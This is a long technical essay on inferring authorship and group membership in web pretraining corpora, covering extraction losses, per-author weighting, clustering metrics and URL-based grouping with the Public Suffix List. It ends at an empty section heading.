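# Inferring authorship and group membership for unlabeled web text in training corpora

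## What a web corpus records about its writers

A language model is first trained on a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text that developers gather mostly from the public web. Web pages seldom carry reliable information about who wrote them, and the software that turns pages into training text deletes much of what they do carry. Inferring authorship in such a corpus means working out from the remaining clues which texts come from the same writer or community. The aim is usually not to name the writer. For example, someone who wants every writer to count equally in training needs to know only whether forty pages were written by one person or by forty different people.

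### Why the quantity of writing matters

Ordinary pretraining averages the prediction error over tokens. Suppose a corpus has N tokens, and the model gives each token x_t a probability p(x_t | earlier text). The training loss, which is the quantity that training pushes down, is

L = −(1/N) · Σ_t log p(x_t | earlier text)

Now sort the tokens by writer. Let n_a be the number of tokens that writer a contributed, and L_a the average loss on those tokens alone. The same loss then reads

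L = Σ_a (n_a / N) · L_a

A writer's weight in a corpus is their share of its tokens, so a blogger with two million tokens has a thousand times the weight of a forum member with two thousand. The largest contributors may not be individuals. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) examined C4, a widely used English corpus of 156 billion tokens, and found that the website with the most text in it was patents.google.com, where some of the English text is machine-translated from foreign patents.

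Per-author balancing would remove the advantage of volume. The simplest version replaces each writer's share n_a/N with 1/A, where A is the number of writers, though gentler formulas exist. If a model should reflect how a population writes and thinks, an opinion that a million people each expressed once should outweigh one that a hundred people repeated daily for years. Token averaging can easily give the opposite result. A fair objection is that people who write a lot sometimes do so because they know a lot, and strict equality would give a twenty-word comment as much influence as a shelf of textbooks. A developer who cares only about the model's abilities may have little use for balancing. A developer who does want it needs to know who wrote what in order to compute n_a.

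Developers already reweight their corpora by other criteria. For its open language model *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI sorted web documents into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers, chose a proportion for each topic, and allowed the best documents to appear up to seven times. Writers whose pages score well can therefore have their text counted up to seven times, on top of any advantage from length. The same method could weight documents by author if they had author labels, but they lack them because of earlier steps in the pipeline.

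### From crawl to plain text

Two invented pages illustrate the losses. The first is a blog post about baking bread in winter, at anna.example.com/2023/winter-bread. It has the line "By Anna Kowal" under the title, a short biography in a sidebar, an invitation to write to anna@example.com, and two comments from readers. The second is a forum thread about a leaking tap, at forum.example.org/thread/4821. In its four posts, rustybolt asks a question, mk77 and OldTom answer, and rustybolt reports back. Each post shows a username linked to a profile, a time, and the post's number in the thread.

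Both pages enter the pipeline through a crawl, in which a program visits web addresses and saves what it finds. Most public corpora start from the archives of Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that has crawled the web since 2007. Its April 2024 crawl holds 2.7 billion pages, according to the report on *FineWeb*, a large English corpus that Hugging Face made from those archives. *FLUX* (2026), a paper on preparing pretraining data, describes the three kinds of file that Common Crawl publishes. WARC files preserve the server's response and the page's full HTML (the markup language of web pages), WET files contain plain text that Common Crawl has already extracted, and WAT files hold structured metadata. The WARC file still contains everything the pages included about Anna and the forum members, including the byline, the usernames, the profile links and the markup that separates one post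 from the next.

Most of the evidence disappears in the next step, text extraction. An extractor tries to keep a page's main content and discard the boilerplate around it, such as menus, advertisements and footers. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (Li, Gardner and colleagues, 2026) describes how the makers of C4 and the first Dolma corpus took Common Crawl's ready-made WET text, while later teams ran their own extractors: Trafilatura for FineWeb, Resiliparse for DCLM and jusText for Nemotron-CC. These tools work by rules. jusText, for instance, judges a block of text by its length, the proportion of it that is links, and how many common function words it has. By those criteria, a username linked to a profile closely resembles a menu entry.

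The choice of extractor also affects which writers a corpus includes, so two corpora from the same crawl can contain rather different sets of people. Li and colleagues ran three extractors over the same pages, then applied identical filters, and found that only 39 per cent of the pages that survived did so under more than one extractor. For about one in thirteen websites with at least 50 surviving pages, a single extractor accounted for 80 per cent or more of them.

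Some of these tools perform worst on forums. *WCXB* (Foley, 2026), a benchmark of 2,008 pages of seven types, scores extractors from 0 to 1 by the overlap between the words they return and the words a correct extraction should contain. Trafilatura scored 0.924 on articles and 0.575 on forum pages, while Resiliparse scored 0.871 and 0.758. The forum scores rest on only 113 pages, but they are low because many forums mark up their posts as comments, and an extractor that treats comments as boilerplate removes them. An extractor will probably keep nearly all of Anna's post, though perhaps not the readers' comments. From the thread about the tap, it may keep only rustybolt's question and none of the replies.

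Newer extractors use a small language model instead of rules, and they preserve forum posts better but authorship worse. *Dripper*, also known as MinerU-HTML, had the highest forum score among the leading systems in Foley's comparison, at 0.794. A larger model labelled its training data, and the labelling prompt in *Dripper* (2025) marks author names, publication times, usernames and post numbers for removal, along with any block whose status is unclear. Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *AICC*, used this extractor to build a corpus of 7.3 trillion tokens. Their benchmark's annotation rules count posts and comments as content because humans produced them, but treat usernames and timestamps as automatic metadata. This distinction seems sensible for training a model to write fluent prose, but it turns the four posts in the thread about the tap into a run of paragraphs with no sign of where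 one person stops and another starts, and nothing connects rustybolt's second post to the first.

The prompt has one exception, under which author names stay when they describe the page's subject, such as a book on sale. A bookshop's page would keep a novelist's name even though the novelist did not write the page, while the novelist's own blog post would lose it. This could mislead anyone who searches the finished text for names.

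Some pipelines keep bylines. The cleaning prompt in *UltraX* (2026), a system in which a language model edits text after extraction, preserves information about the author where it has context, but removes the headings of comment sections. The prompts in *Semantic Outlier Removal with Embedding Models and LLMs* (2025) instead exclude author names, biographies, datelines and blog names. *ReScraper* (Yu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. It trains one small model to extract and clean pages, using examples produced by three other models. The cleaning prompt keeps lines of the form "By [Name]", but it receives text that Dripper has already stripped, so it can keep only the bylines that Dripper left in. The same prompt deletes email addresses, telephone numbers and postal addresses. In one example, a monthly post about house prices in the Canadian city of Moncton loses its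 closing invitation to email the writer.

Yu and colleagues' model can also completely rewrite a page that has some educational value but is too messy to keep. Rewriting removes the writer's own wording, a clue that every other step leaves at least partly in place.

### Filtering, deduplication and masking

Filters then discard pages in the wrong language, spam, very short pages, and text that looks unlike ordinary prose. The *Olmo 3* pipeline began with 252.6 billion documents, each the text from one web address, and its filters left 38.8 billion. If the filters remove every page a person wrote, later weighting cannot restore that person. The losses are also uneven. C4's list of banned words, for example, removed text in some dialects of English more often than in others.

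Some filters delete bylines by accident. C4's rules drop any line that does not end in a punctuation mark such as a full stop, and any line of fewer than three words. The first rule removes "By Anna Kowal", and either rule would remove "rustybolt". Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) adopted the punctuation rule for *Dolma*, a corpus of three trillion tokens, because it improved the models they trained. They applied it to every stretch of text that ends in a line break. Li and colleagues list both C4 and Dolma among the corpora that use Common Crawl's own plain text, with no separate extractor to strip the names first, so the punctuation filter probably removed many of them.

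Deduplication removes repeated text, and it can change who appears to have written a text. In the *Olmo 3* pipeline, exact copies made up 67 per cent of the documents that had passed the filters. A second pass looked for near-copies, such as the same article on several sites with different headers, and kept the version Common Crawl had fetched most recently. If a recipe site copied Anna's post and the crawler reached the copy a month after the original, this pass would keep the copy and drop the version from anna.example.com. A third pass cut repeated passages of 500 bytes or more, leaving at least one occurrence in the corpus. It could cut repeats of a long biography that appears under all of an author's posts, or of a long forum post that another member quotes in full.

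Lighter deduplication creates the opposite distortion. Hugging Face deduplicated each FineWeb crawl separately. The *FineWeb Datasheet* records that the team also tried keeping one copy of each web address across all the crawls, which removed 71.5 per cent of 20 trillion tokens. Models trained on the reduced set performed worse, so the team kept the repeats. A writer's weight in such a corpus can therefore depend on how long a page has stayed online as well as how much the writer wrote.

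The last step in removing text is masking personal data, and the main web corpora mask only a narrow range of it. FineWeb's makers used pattern matching to anonymise email addresses and public IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet). This step would mask Anna's email address but leave her name if it occurred in the body of the post. The address is often the better clue, because two people called Anna Kowal do not share one. Soldaini and colleagues also filtered personal information from Dolma, and noted that earlier recipes had not discussed doing so. For the academic PDFs in the *Olmo 3* data, the developers considered whether each type of document was meant for the public, so a conference paper keeps its authors' names and employers, while a bank statement with the same details is removed entirely.

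### What the stored record holds

Each document then becomes one row in a dataset. The list below shows every field in FineWeb and what it would contain for Anna's post.

| Field | Contents for Anna's post | Value as a clue to authorship |
|---|---|---|
| text | The body of the post | Writing style, and any name left in the prose |
| url | anna.example.com/2023/winter-bread | Strong: the site appears to belong to one person |
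| id, file_path | Common Crawl's identifier and the WARC file | None directly, but they lead back to the raw page |
| dump, date | The crawl, and the time of the visit | Weak: this is not the date of writing |
| language, language_score | English, with the classifier's confidence | Very weak |
| token_count | Length in tokens | None, though balancing needs it |

There is no field for an author, a site's owner or a username. The records in *Ultra FineWeb L1*, a dataset with pages from July 2025, are similar. They give the URL, the language, and the identifier, date and source file of the crawl. The URL is usually the best clue left to who wrote a page. Of the two invented pages, the blog has a URL that comes close to identifying its writer, as long as the text includes no readers' comments. The thread's URL identifies a community, and possibly a topic, but can't distinguish between the three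 people who share it.

Corpus builders leave out an author field partly out of habit. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) describes a corpus of European Portuguese built with a standard Trafilatura step, extended to store each page's title as metadata, and reports no loss of efficiency. Extracting an author's name would presumably add little processing wherever the page marks it clearly. For existing corpora, the fields that point to the WARC file matter most, because the original page still has its byline, its usernames and the boundaries between its posts. Anyone who reprocesses the raw archives can recover these, except where deduplication kept a copy of the text and discarded the original page.

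### The judgment of 2021, and the available proxies

Dodge and colleagues wanted to know whether C4's filters had disproportionately removed writing by minorities. Answering that would ordinarily require knowing who the writers were, but they called determining the "(potentially minority) identity" of a document's author "both infeasible and ethically questionable", and measured the dialect of the text instead. They also observed that crawled text often lacks information about its authors.

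They meant social identity, such as a writer's race or ethnicity, which is harder to establish than whether two pages share an author. Their judgment may therefore hold for some kinds of grouping and fail for others. The pipeline partly supports it, since much of the evidence is missing from the stored text but a good deal of it still exists in the archives. The ethical part of their judgment does not depend on what is technically possible, and better tools could make it more pressing. The following sections test both the technical and ethical parts, one family of proxies at a time. A proxy is an observable feature that stands in for the unknown author or group.

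Web addresses are the easiest proxy to use, since nearly every record has one, and researchers can sort pages with them by site or by section of a site. Names and account identifiers come closer to identifying individual people, but getting them usually requires going back to the raw HTML. Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, needs only the text and compares habits of vocabulary, grammar and punctuation. Evidence about a site's location or the organisation behind it can connect pages to a country or a social group without identifying any single writer. Dialect and other features of language can suggest a writer's background, but Dodge and colleagues declined to infer an author's identity from the dialect of a text.

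## Choosing what counts as one author, and scoring a grouping

Before applying any of these proxies, a developer has to decide whether to count each person, account, site, organisation or community as one author. Web pages reveal the person less often than they reveal one of the others. The choice determines who gets an equal say.

### Five candidate units

If the unit is the person, Anna Kowal counts once, no matter how many blogs she keeps or what name she uses to comment on other people's. The argument for balancing opinions depends on how many people hold a view, so this is the right unit for it. The person is also the hardest unit to observe, because it requires linking texts across sites that have nothing in common except the writer.

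Accounts are easier because platforms keep track of them. *Towards Federated Foundation Models* (Charles, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) compares ten grouped text datasets. Four of these datasets have one group per account. The median Reddit account has 257 words, and the median Stack Overflow account has about 2,700. If each account counts as one author, someone with five accounts gets five shares, while colleagues who post through a shared account split one.

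Other datasets are grouped by divisions already present in the text. Charles and colleagues divided C4 by web domain, Wikipedia by article, and a collection of 18,000 books by title to simulate training on data held by many separate parties. Some of these units would be poorly suited to balancing authors. Many people write each Wikipedia article, so equal weight per article would balance subjects instead. Equal weight per title would give a novelist with thirty books thirty times the weight of a novelist with one.

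If each site counts once, Anna's blog has as much influence as a forum with 10,000 members. Counting each organisation once makes sense when its text states a shared position, as a press release does, but makes less sense for a newspaper, whose 200 reporters and columnists would have to share the weight of one author. Equal weight per community gives a member of a ten-person forum, on average, a thousand times the influence of a member of a 10,000-person forum. A developer who wants to preserve the language of small communities might accept that, but one who wants to reflect public opinion should not.

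### Pages that fit none of the units well

In the thread about the leaking tap, three people wrote one document. A developer who still has the boundaries between posts can split the document and credit each person with their own words. Otherwise, the developer can only credit the whole forum or guess how to divide the tokens. A developer who wants to treat each person as a separate author therefore has to record the boundaries before extracting the text.

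A company's product page may pass through a copywriter, a manager and a lawyer, none of whom is expressing a personal view, so the company seems the more natural author. But if each company is one author, every online shop counts as much as a person, and there are a great many shops. One alternative is to give corporate text a fixed proportion of the training data and balance authors only within the rest.

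A translation has two candidate authors, since the ideas come from the original writer and the wording from a translator or a translation program. For balancing opinions, the original writer should count as the author. Otherwise someone whose essay appears on ten sites in ten languages would count as ten people, and ordinary deduplication would miss the copies because they have few words in common. The translator matters more for balancing writing styles.

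Text written by AI is a large and growing case. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated that about 24 per cent of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They sampled 5.1 million pages with at least 500 characters of main text from Common Crawl snapshots going back to 2019, and ran one AI detector on all of them and a second on those with English. They used pages from before 2022, which they assumed to contain almost no AI text, to estimate how often the detectors wrongly flag human writing, and collections of known AI text to estimate how much the detectors miss. They corrected the counts for both errors with a statistical model. For pages only in English, the estimate was 32.8 per cent.

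These figures include pages that a person wrote and a model revised, so the share with no human author must be smaller. The estimates are also less certain than the published range of 22.9 to 24.4 per cent suggests. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a study for the Pew Research Center, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) found signs of AI authorship on only 10 per cent of English pages in July 2026. They used one of the same detectors but did not correct for its errors. Visokay and colleagues estimate that this detector catches about 73 per cent of fully AI-generated English text. Correcting for the misses would raise Pew's figure only to about 14 per cent. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences in how the studies selected pages, extracted their text and set the threshold for flagging a page.

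AI text makes up a larger share of new pages than of the web as a whole, so a corpus that favours recent pages will contain proportionally more of it. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, classified roughly 35 per cent of newly published English-language websites as AI-generated or AI-assisted by mid-2025. Bestvater and colleagues found about the same share among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, although only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a date. *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (Axios, 2025) reported a count by the firm Graphite in which AI and human articles had been roughly equal in number since November 2024.

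Visokay and colleagues ranked sites by how many other sites link to them and how important those linking sites are. They found AI text on 11.6 per cent of pages in the top tier and 27.5 per cent in the bottom one, which includes small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. A web address comes closest to identifying one writer on personal sites, so AI text makes the site a weaker proxy for the author where that proxy should work best.

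Where AI has only edited a page, the person who drafted it still seems the right author, though the editing may blur their style. For fully generated text, a developer could credit the publisher, treat each model as a single author, or leave the text out. Crediting the publisher rewards anyone who fills many sites with generated text. The other two options require deciding whether each page was generated, and detectors are much better at estimating totals than at judging single pages. The main detector in Visokay and colleagues' study wrongly flagged 4.5 per cent of the English-only pages from before 2022, and 28.5 per cent of the bilingual ones. Dropping every flagged page would therefore exclude many human writers, and bilingual sites would be affected most.

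### How much web text has one author

Surveys of page types give a rough idea of how often a page has one human author. *Organize the Web* (Wettig, Lo and colleagues, 2025) sorted a cleaned corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 formats, using a small classifier trained to imitate a large language model. The formats do not indicate how many people wrote a page, so the division by authorship below is an interpretation of the format definitions.

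| Probable author | Formats | Share of the corpus |
|---|---|---|
| One person | Personal blogs (22.9%), essays and other nonfiction, creative writing, personal "about" pages | 32.5% |
| One or a few journalists | News articles | 9.0% |
| Several people | Comment sections and discussion forums (8.3%), question-and-answer forums, user reviews, academic writing, transcripts | 16.2% |
| An organisation | Product pages (11.5%), company news and "about" pages, support pages, documentation, legal notices, FAQs | 19.0% |
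| Unclear | Listings, tutorials, reference articles, listicles, data tables, spam, truncated pages | 23.4% |

On this reading, about a third of web text has one human author, or two-fifths if news articles count. The true figure could be lower, because a page that the classifier labels a personal blog may include readers' comments or AI text. The share also depends on how the text is filtered. FineWeb-Edu, a filter that favours educational pages, leaves the one-person formats at 31 per cent but cuts comments, question-and-answer forums and reviews from 11 per cent to 6 per cent. A filter from the DCLM project raises the one-person formats to 43 per cent and the comments, forums and reviews to 16 per cent.

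In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) used human annotators to survey whole sites instead of pages. They estimated that 27.9 per cent of C4's tokens (95 per cent interval about 16 to 40 per cent) come from sites that mainly host text by users, such as forums, blog hosts and social media. Grouping text by site would merge many writers on each of these sites. Their largest category, with 48.5 per cent of C4's tokens, combines personal websites with those of organisations, so the survey does not show how much of that text individuals wrote.

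### From groups to weights

Suppose a proxy divides a corpus into G groups, and group g has n_g tokens. Equal group weighting gives each group 1/G of the total weight, so each token in group g has weight 1/(G · n_g). If writer a has n_(a,g) tokens in group g, that writer's share is

w_a = (1/G) · Σ_g n_(a,g) / n_g

With a perfect grouping, every writer has exactly one group and a share of 1/G. A split error divides one writer's text among k groups and raises that writer's share to k/G. A merge error puts several writers in one group, where they divide 1/G in proportion to their tokens, so the prolific writers again get most of the share.

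An invented corpus shows how large these effects can be. It has 1,000 blogs of 2,000 words each, all under one registered domain but each with its own hostname, such as anna.example.com. Another 100 people each have their own site of 20,000 words. One more person owns ten domains with 5,000 words on each. Counting each word as a token, the corpus has 4,050,000 tokens and 1,101 writers. Grouping by registered domain produces 111 groups (1 + 100 + 10), and grouping by hostname produces 1,110 (1,000 + 100 + 10).

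| Share of one writer | Token weighting | Registered-domain grouping | Hostname grouping | True authorship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of the 1,000 bloggers | 0.049% | 0.0009% | 0.090% | 0.091% |
| One of the 100 site owners | 0.49% | 0.90% | 0.090% | 0.091% |
| The owner of ten domains | 1.23% | 9.01% | 0.90% | 0.091% |

Registered-domain grouping is worse than no balancing at all. It gives each blogger about a hundredth of a fair share, whereas token weighting gives more than half. The owner of ten domains has 25 times a blogger's weight under token weighting and 10,000 times under registered-domain grouping. Hostname grouping corrects nearly all of the imbalance in this corpus, though the owner of ten domains still counts ten times. If the blog host put all the blogs on one hostname, with addresses such as example.com/anna, hostname grouping would do no better than registered-domain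 grouping.

Equal weighting also lets anyone who can produce sites cheaply gain a larger share of the total weight. Suppose the example also includes an operator with 1,000 domains, each holding a single AI-written page of 500 words. The operator's share is 11 per cent under token weighting, but 47 per cent under hostname grouping and 90 per cent under registered-domain grouping, because with equal weighting it depends only on the number of groups.

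### Scoring a grouping

The usual scores come from research on author name disambiguation, the task of working out which of several researchers with the same name wrote each publication. *A fast and integrative algorithm for clustering performance evaluation* (2021) has an example with eight items. Suppose they are texts by three writers. The first wrote texts 1 to 3, the second wrote 4 and 5, and the third wrote 6 to 8. A proxy groups the first writer's texts correctly but merges the other five into one group.

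Pairwise precision is the share of text pairs put together by the proxy that have the same author. Here the proxy puts 13 pairs together and 7 are right, so precision is 54 per cent. Pairwise recall is the share of same-author pairs that the proxy puts together, which is 7 out of 7. *Evaluating author name disambiguation for digital libraries* (2018) explains that merge errors lower pairwise precision and split errors lower pairwise recall.

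The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of texts, so prolific authors dominate these scores. *A precision-driven evaluation protocol for author name disambiguation* (Cappelli, Colavizza and Peroni, 2026) gives the example of a system that splits one author's ten papers into two groups of five, which loses 25 true pairs. These scores are therefore poorly suited to balancing, which is meant to stop prolific authors from dominating.

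B-cubed scores look at one text at a time. For text i, let P(i) be the group where the proxy puts it and T(i) the set of all texts by its true author. With N texts in total,

B-cubed precision = (1/N) · Σ_i |P(i) ∩ T(i)| / |P(i)|

B-cubed recall = (1/N) · Σ_i |P(i) ∩ T(i)| / |T(i)|

Precision is therefore the average fraction of a text's group that its own author wrote, and recall is the average fraction of that author's texts that the group contains. In the example with eight texts, precision is 70 per cent and recall is 100 per cent. Merging different authors lowers precision and splitting one author's texts lowers recall, as with pairs, but a prolific author now counts in proportion to the number of texts they wrote instead of the square of that number.

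The invented corpus shows what these scores can hide. Suppose every document in it has 500 words.

| Score | Registered-domain grouping | Hostname grouping |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise precision | 1.0% | 100% |
| Pairwise recall | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| B-cubed precision | 50.7% | 100% |
| B-cubed recall | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| B-cubed precision, averaged over writers | 9.3% | 100% |
| B-cubed recall, averaged over writers | 99.9% | 99.9% |

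Ordinary B-cubed precision makes registered-domain grouping look half right, although that grouping merges 1,000 of the 1,101 writers. Averaging precision within each writer's documents and then across writers gives 9.3 per cent, and this measure better fits the purpose of per-author balancing. No version of recall does much to reveal that the owner of ten domains gets ten times a fair share, even under hostname grouping. A developer should therefore also compare each writer's share with 1/A, where A is the true number of writers, and look at the largest and smallest shares.

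Cappelli and colleagues propose separate scores for merging and splitting that count groups instead of texts. Their merge score averages the fraction of surplus authors in each group over all groups, from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). It suits lists of publications, but registered-domain grouping would score an almost perfect 0.009 here because the 1,000 merged bloggers occupy only one of the 111 groups. They also argue that merges are generally worse than splits because merges are harder to undo. For balancing, a merge takes nearly all the weight from the people it affects, while a split takes a little from everyone else. Their ranking therefore seems right for accidental errors, but it does not hold for the operator with 1,000 domains.

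Precision and recall usually describe only the text that a proxy has labelled, so a developer also needs its coverage, the share of documents or tokens with any label. A byline reader that worked only on the 100 single-author sites would have perfect precision and cover 49 per cent of the tokens, but only 9 per cent of the writers. *How to Evaluate Entity Resolution Systems* (Binette, Baek and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar practice at Statistics Canada, where analysts who link records are advised to report the overall linkage rate and how much it varies between subgroups.

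Calculating any of these scores except coverage requires some texts whose true authors are known, and a small benchmark can make a bad proxy look better than it is. Binette and colleagues warn that precision on benchmark datasets is often close to 1 even when it is much lower in the full data, because a small sample contains few texts by different authors that a system could wrongly merge. Registered-domain grouping has a pairwise precision of under 0.1 per cent over all 1,000 blogs, but it would score 7.7 per cent on a benchmark that included only ten of them.

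Binette and colleagues propose sampling whole authors, finding everything each one wrote, and comparing the result with the grouping of the entire dataset. One author with 10 records in a database of about a million yields 45 pairs that belong together and about 10 million that do not. They tested this on US patents, where each record names an inventor. Finding everything a person has written on the web is much harder, and an undiscovered second account would make recall look better than it is.

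## Grouping pages by web address

The web address has more complete coverage than any other proxy. But it identifies only where a text appeared, and anywhere from one person to millions may write there.

### From a URL to a group

The procedure has four steps:

1. Parse the URL. Separate the hostname from the path, convert the hostname to lower case, and drop any port number and a leading "www".
2. Find the registered domain by comparing the hostname with the Public Suffix List.
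3. Decide whether to keep the subdomain, so that anna.example.com and ben.example.com form two groups, or drop it, so that they form one.
4. Look in the path for a user name, using patterns such as /@name, /author/name or the older /~name. If there is one, add it to the group's label.

The second step needs a list because counting dots does not work. Someone who registers a name under .com controls the last two parts of the address, as in example.com, but under .co.uk they control the last three, as in example.co.uk. A program that always kept the last two parts would put every .co.uk site into one group. Each registry sets its own policy, so the maintainers of the Public Suffix List have to record the boundaries one by one. Browsers use the list to stop one site from reading another's cookies.

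A public suffix, such as com or co.uk, is the part of a domain name that the registrant does not control. Mozilla's *Public Suffix List/Uses* defines the registered domain as the public suffix plus one more label, where labels are the parts of the name separated by dots. A mailing-list archive at the IETF, the internet standards body, contains the rules for finding the suffix. A program compares the hostname with every rule in the list, label by label from the right, and an asterisk matches any label. If several rules match, the one with the most labels applies. For news.example.co.uk, both "uk" and "co.uk" match, so the suffix is co.uk and the registered domain is example.co.uk. A few rules are marked as exceptions and override the others. If no rule matches, the suffix is the last label.

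The Public Suffix List has two sections. The ICANN section holds suffixes in the official domain name system, which the organisation ICANN coordinates. The PRIVATE section holds suffixes that companies have submitted because they give subdomains to customers who have no reason to trust each other. In an older copy of the list, this section includes the Italian blog host altervista.org, the page builder carrd.co and Cloudflare's pages.dev. A program that applies both sections treats each customer's site as a separate registered domain, while one that applies only the ICANN section merges all the customer sites under a suffix such as carrd.co.

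The table shows what the procedure does with five invented URLs.

| URL | Public suffix | Registered domain | Name in the path | Best available group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| anna.example.com/2023/winter-bread | com | example.com | None | anna.example.com |
| ryebread.altervista.org/starter | altervista.org | ryebread.altervista.org | None | ryebread.altervista.org |
| example.net/@mk77/10231 | net | example.net | mk77 | example.net/@mk77 |
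| news.example.co.uk/author/jane-doe | co.uk | example.co.uk | jane-doe | Jane Doe, for this page only |
| forum.example.org/thread/4821 | org | example.org | None | The forum |

The list directly identifies a probable author only for the Altervista blog. For Anna's blog, the developer has to know that example.com rents out subdomains, because "anna" could equally be a product or a department. The developer also has to keep the name mk77 paired with example.net, since a different person may use it on another site. Pages with /author/ in the path, such as Jane Doe's, usually list a journalist's articles, but the articles themselves have addresses such as /2024/05/budget, with no name in them. A program needs the links in the raw HTML to connect the articles to the author page.

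Path patterns also produce false names. A page at /user/manual has no author called "manual", and some software catalogues put an @ before package names. A simple safeguard is to accept a pattern on a site only if many different names appear in the same position.

### Whether to keep the subdomain

The PRIVATE section settles this question for some platforms. Its coverage is patchy because listing is voluntary. The Public Suffix List website invites owners who issue subdomains to request inclusion, which they do through GitHub. ICANN (2020) described this process as not difficult for people who know the tool. A platform with no technical reason to join may never apply. Some listed suffixes also have little to do with writing, such as those for Amazon's file storage and customers' home routers.

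The Public Suffix List usually changes a few times a week, and grouping pages with an old copy will merge all the blogs on any platform that has joined since. About ten years ago, a discussion on Mozilla's bug tracker used blogspot.com, Google's blog host, as an example of a PRIVATE entry. A single line in the list can determine whether millions of blogs form one group or separate groups, so developers should record which version of the list they used.

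The number of subdomains is a good clue to whether a domain is an unlisted platform. In *ScrapeGraphAI-100k*, Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues (2026) published records of pages that people had processed with a scraping tool. The pages came from 10,295 hostnames under 8,155 registered domains, so at least 74 per cent of the domains had only one hostname. For those domains, grouping by hostname and grouping by registered domain give the same result. The sample leans heavily towards bookshops and academic publishers, but if the pattern is general, a developer could check the few hundred domains with the most hostnames by hand and apply a rule to the rest.

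Keeping every subdomain separate protects bloggers on shared platforms, but it also lets anyone who wants extra shares create a million subdomains in an afternoon for free. Registering a million domains would cost millions of dollars a year. A reasonable compromise is to group pages by registered domain, apply the PRIVATE section of the Public Suffix List, and keep subdomains separate only for additional platforms that someone has checked.

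Common Crawl has already done much of this work. Its URL index, which Hugging Face hosts, has columns for the hostname and registered domain, and gives each page's location in the raw archive. Common Crawl also uses the Public Suffix List to combine hosts into domains in its map of links between sites. Before relying on the registered-domain column, a developer should check whether it accounts for the list's PRIVATE section.

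### How large the groups are

The best published figures on group sizes come from Dataset Grouper, software that Charles and colleagues wrote to divide large text collections into groups. When they grouped C4 by website, so that everything from nytimes.com was one group, they got 15.6 million groups containing 132 billion words in total.

| Collection | Groups | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Mean (calculated) |
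|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4, by domain | 15.6 million | 82 words | 815 words | 11,000 words | 8,500 words |
| CC-News, by domain | 8,800 | 303 words | 5,000 words | 63,000 words | 34,000 words |

The mean for C4 is about 8,500 words per domain (132 billion words divided by 15.6 million domains), which is ten times the median because a few very large domains pull it up. Charles and colleagues found that domain sizes are close to log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. An exactly log-normal distribution with the same median and 90th percentile would have a mean of about 6,400 words, so the largest domains hold even more text than they would in that distribution.

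The mean matters because it decides who gains from equal weighting. In a corpus of W words and G groups, it changes the weight of each word in a group of n words from 1/W to 1/(G · n). That multiplies the weight by

(1/(G · n)) / (1/W) = (W/G) / n

which is the mean group size divided by the size of the word's own group.

| Domain | Words | Change in each word's weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 82 | × 103 |
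| Median | 815 | × 10 |
| 90th percentile | 11,000 | × 0.77 |
| An invented very large site | 10 million | × 0.0008 |

The smaller half of the domains have at most 815 words each, so together they hold less than 5 per cent of C4. Weighting domains equally would raise their share to 50 per cent, and would raise the share of the smallest tenth from at most about 0.1 per cent to 10 per cent. Many of these small domains are probably shop fronts, placeholder pages or the one page of a larger site that survived filtering, in which case equal weighting would make a model learn mostly from fragments. The extra weight would serve the purpose of per-author balancing if most of the small domains were instead the sites of people who write little.

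### A few hosts supply much of the text

A few sites supply a large part of most corpora. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) counted the pages from each hostname in DCLM, a filtered English corpus. The top 0.2 per cent of hostnames supplied 41.6 per cent of the data, and the top 2 per cent supplied 65.1 per cent.

Concentration can be much higher in a specialised corpus. In *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) processed 26 crawls, made between 2012 and 2025, of the websites of German universities and other institutions that award doctorates. Half of the tokens from web pages came from 37 hosts, and half of the tokens from PDF files came from 162. One host supplied 9.3 per cent of the web-page tokens from 0.09 per cent of the documents. Its documents averaged roughly 200,000 tokens, compared with a median of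 337 for the whole collection. Documents of that length are more likely to be catalogues, databases or digitised books than unusually long pages written by academics.

Idahl and colleagues point out that one institution, such as a university, may run many hosts. Combining each institution's hosts would change the count. They also kept the host and crawl history of every text, so users can cap or reweight the dominant hosts.

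The size of a group depends on the crawler as well as on the people who write. Common Crawl's *Introducing the Host Index* (2025) presents a dataset with one row per known host per crawl. The rows give the number of pages fetched, the number of redirects and missing pages, the share of pages not in English, and details of sites that refuse the crawler. The number of pages from one site can change greatly between crawls. Common Crawl reports that it kept far fewer pages from its own website in 2020 than later, when the site had become more popular.

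In *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, Ostendorff (2026) used the host index to check how fully Common Crawl covers each site. Most hosts in the crawl he examined were almost completely covered, but tens of millions of good pages remained unfetched, most of them on a small share of hosts. Equal group weighting helps here because a site's weight no longer depends on how many of its pages the crawler fetched, although a site that blocks the crawler still gets no weight.

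Ostendorff also measured how much pages from the same host resemble each other. He scored about three million pages from 532,628 hosts with ten automatic classifiers, six for quality and four for topic. Differences between hosts accounted for 43 to 62 per cent of the variation in the scores, and differences among pages on the same host accounted for the rest. One can therefore infer a fair amount about a page from its host. But the result does not establish whether a host has one writer, because one person's pages also vary and a newspaper's editors may hold hundreds of reporters to a similar standard.

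### Where sites and authors diverge

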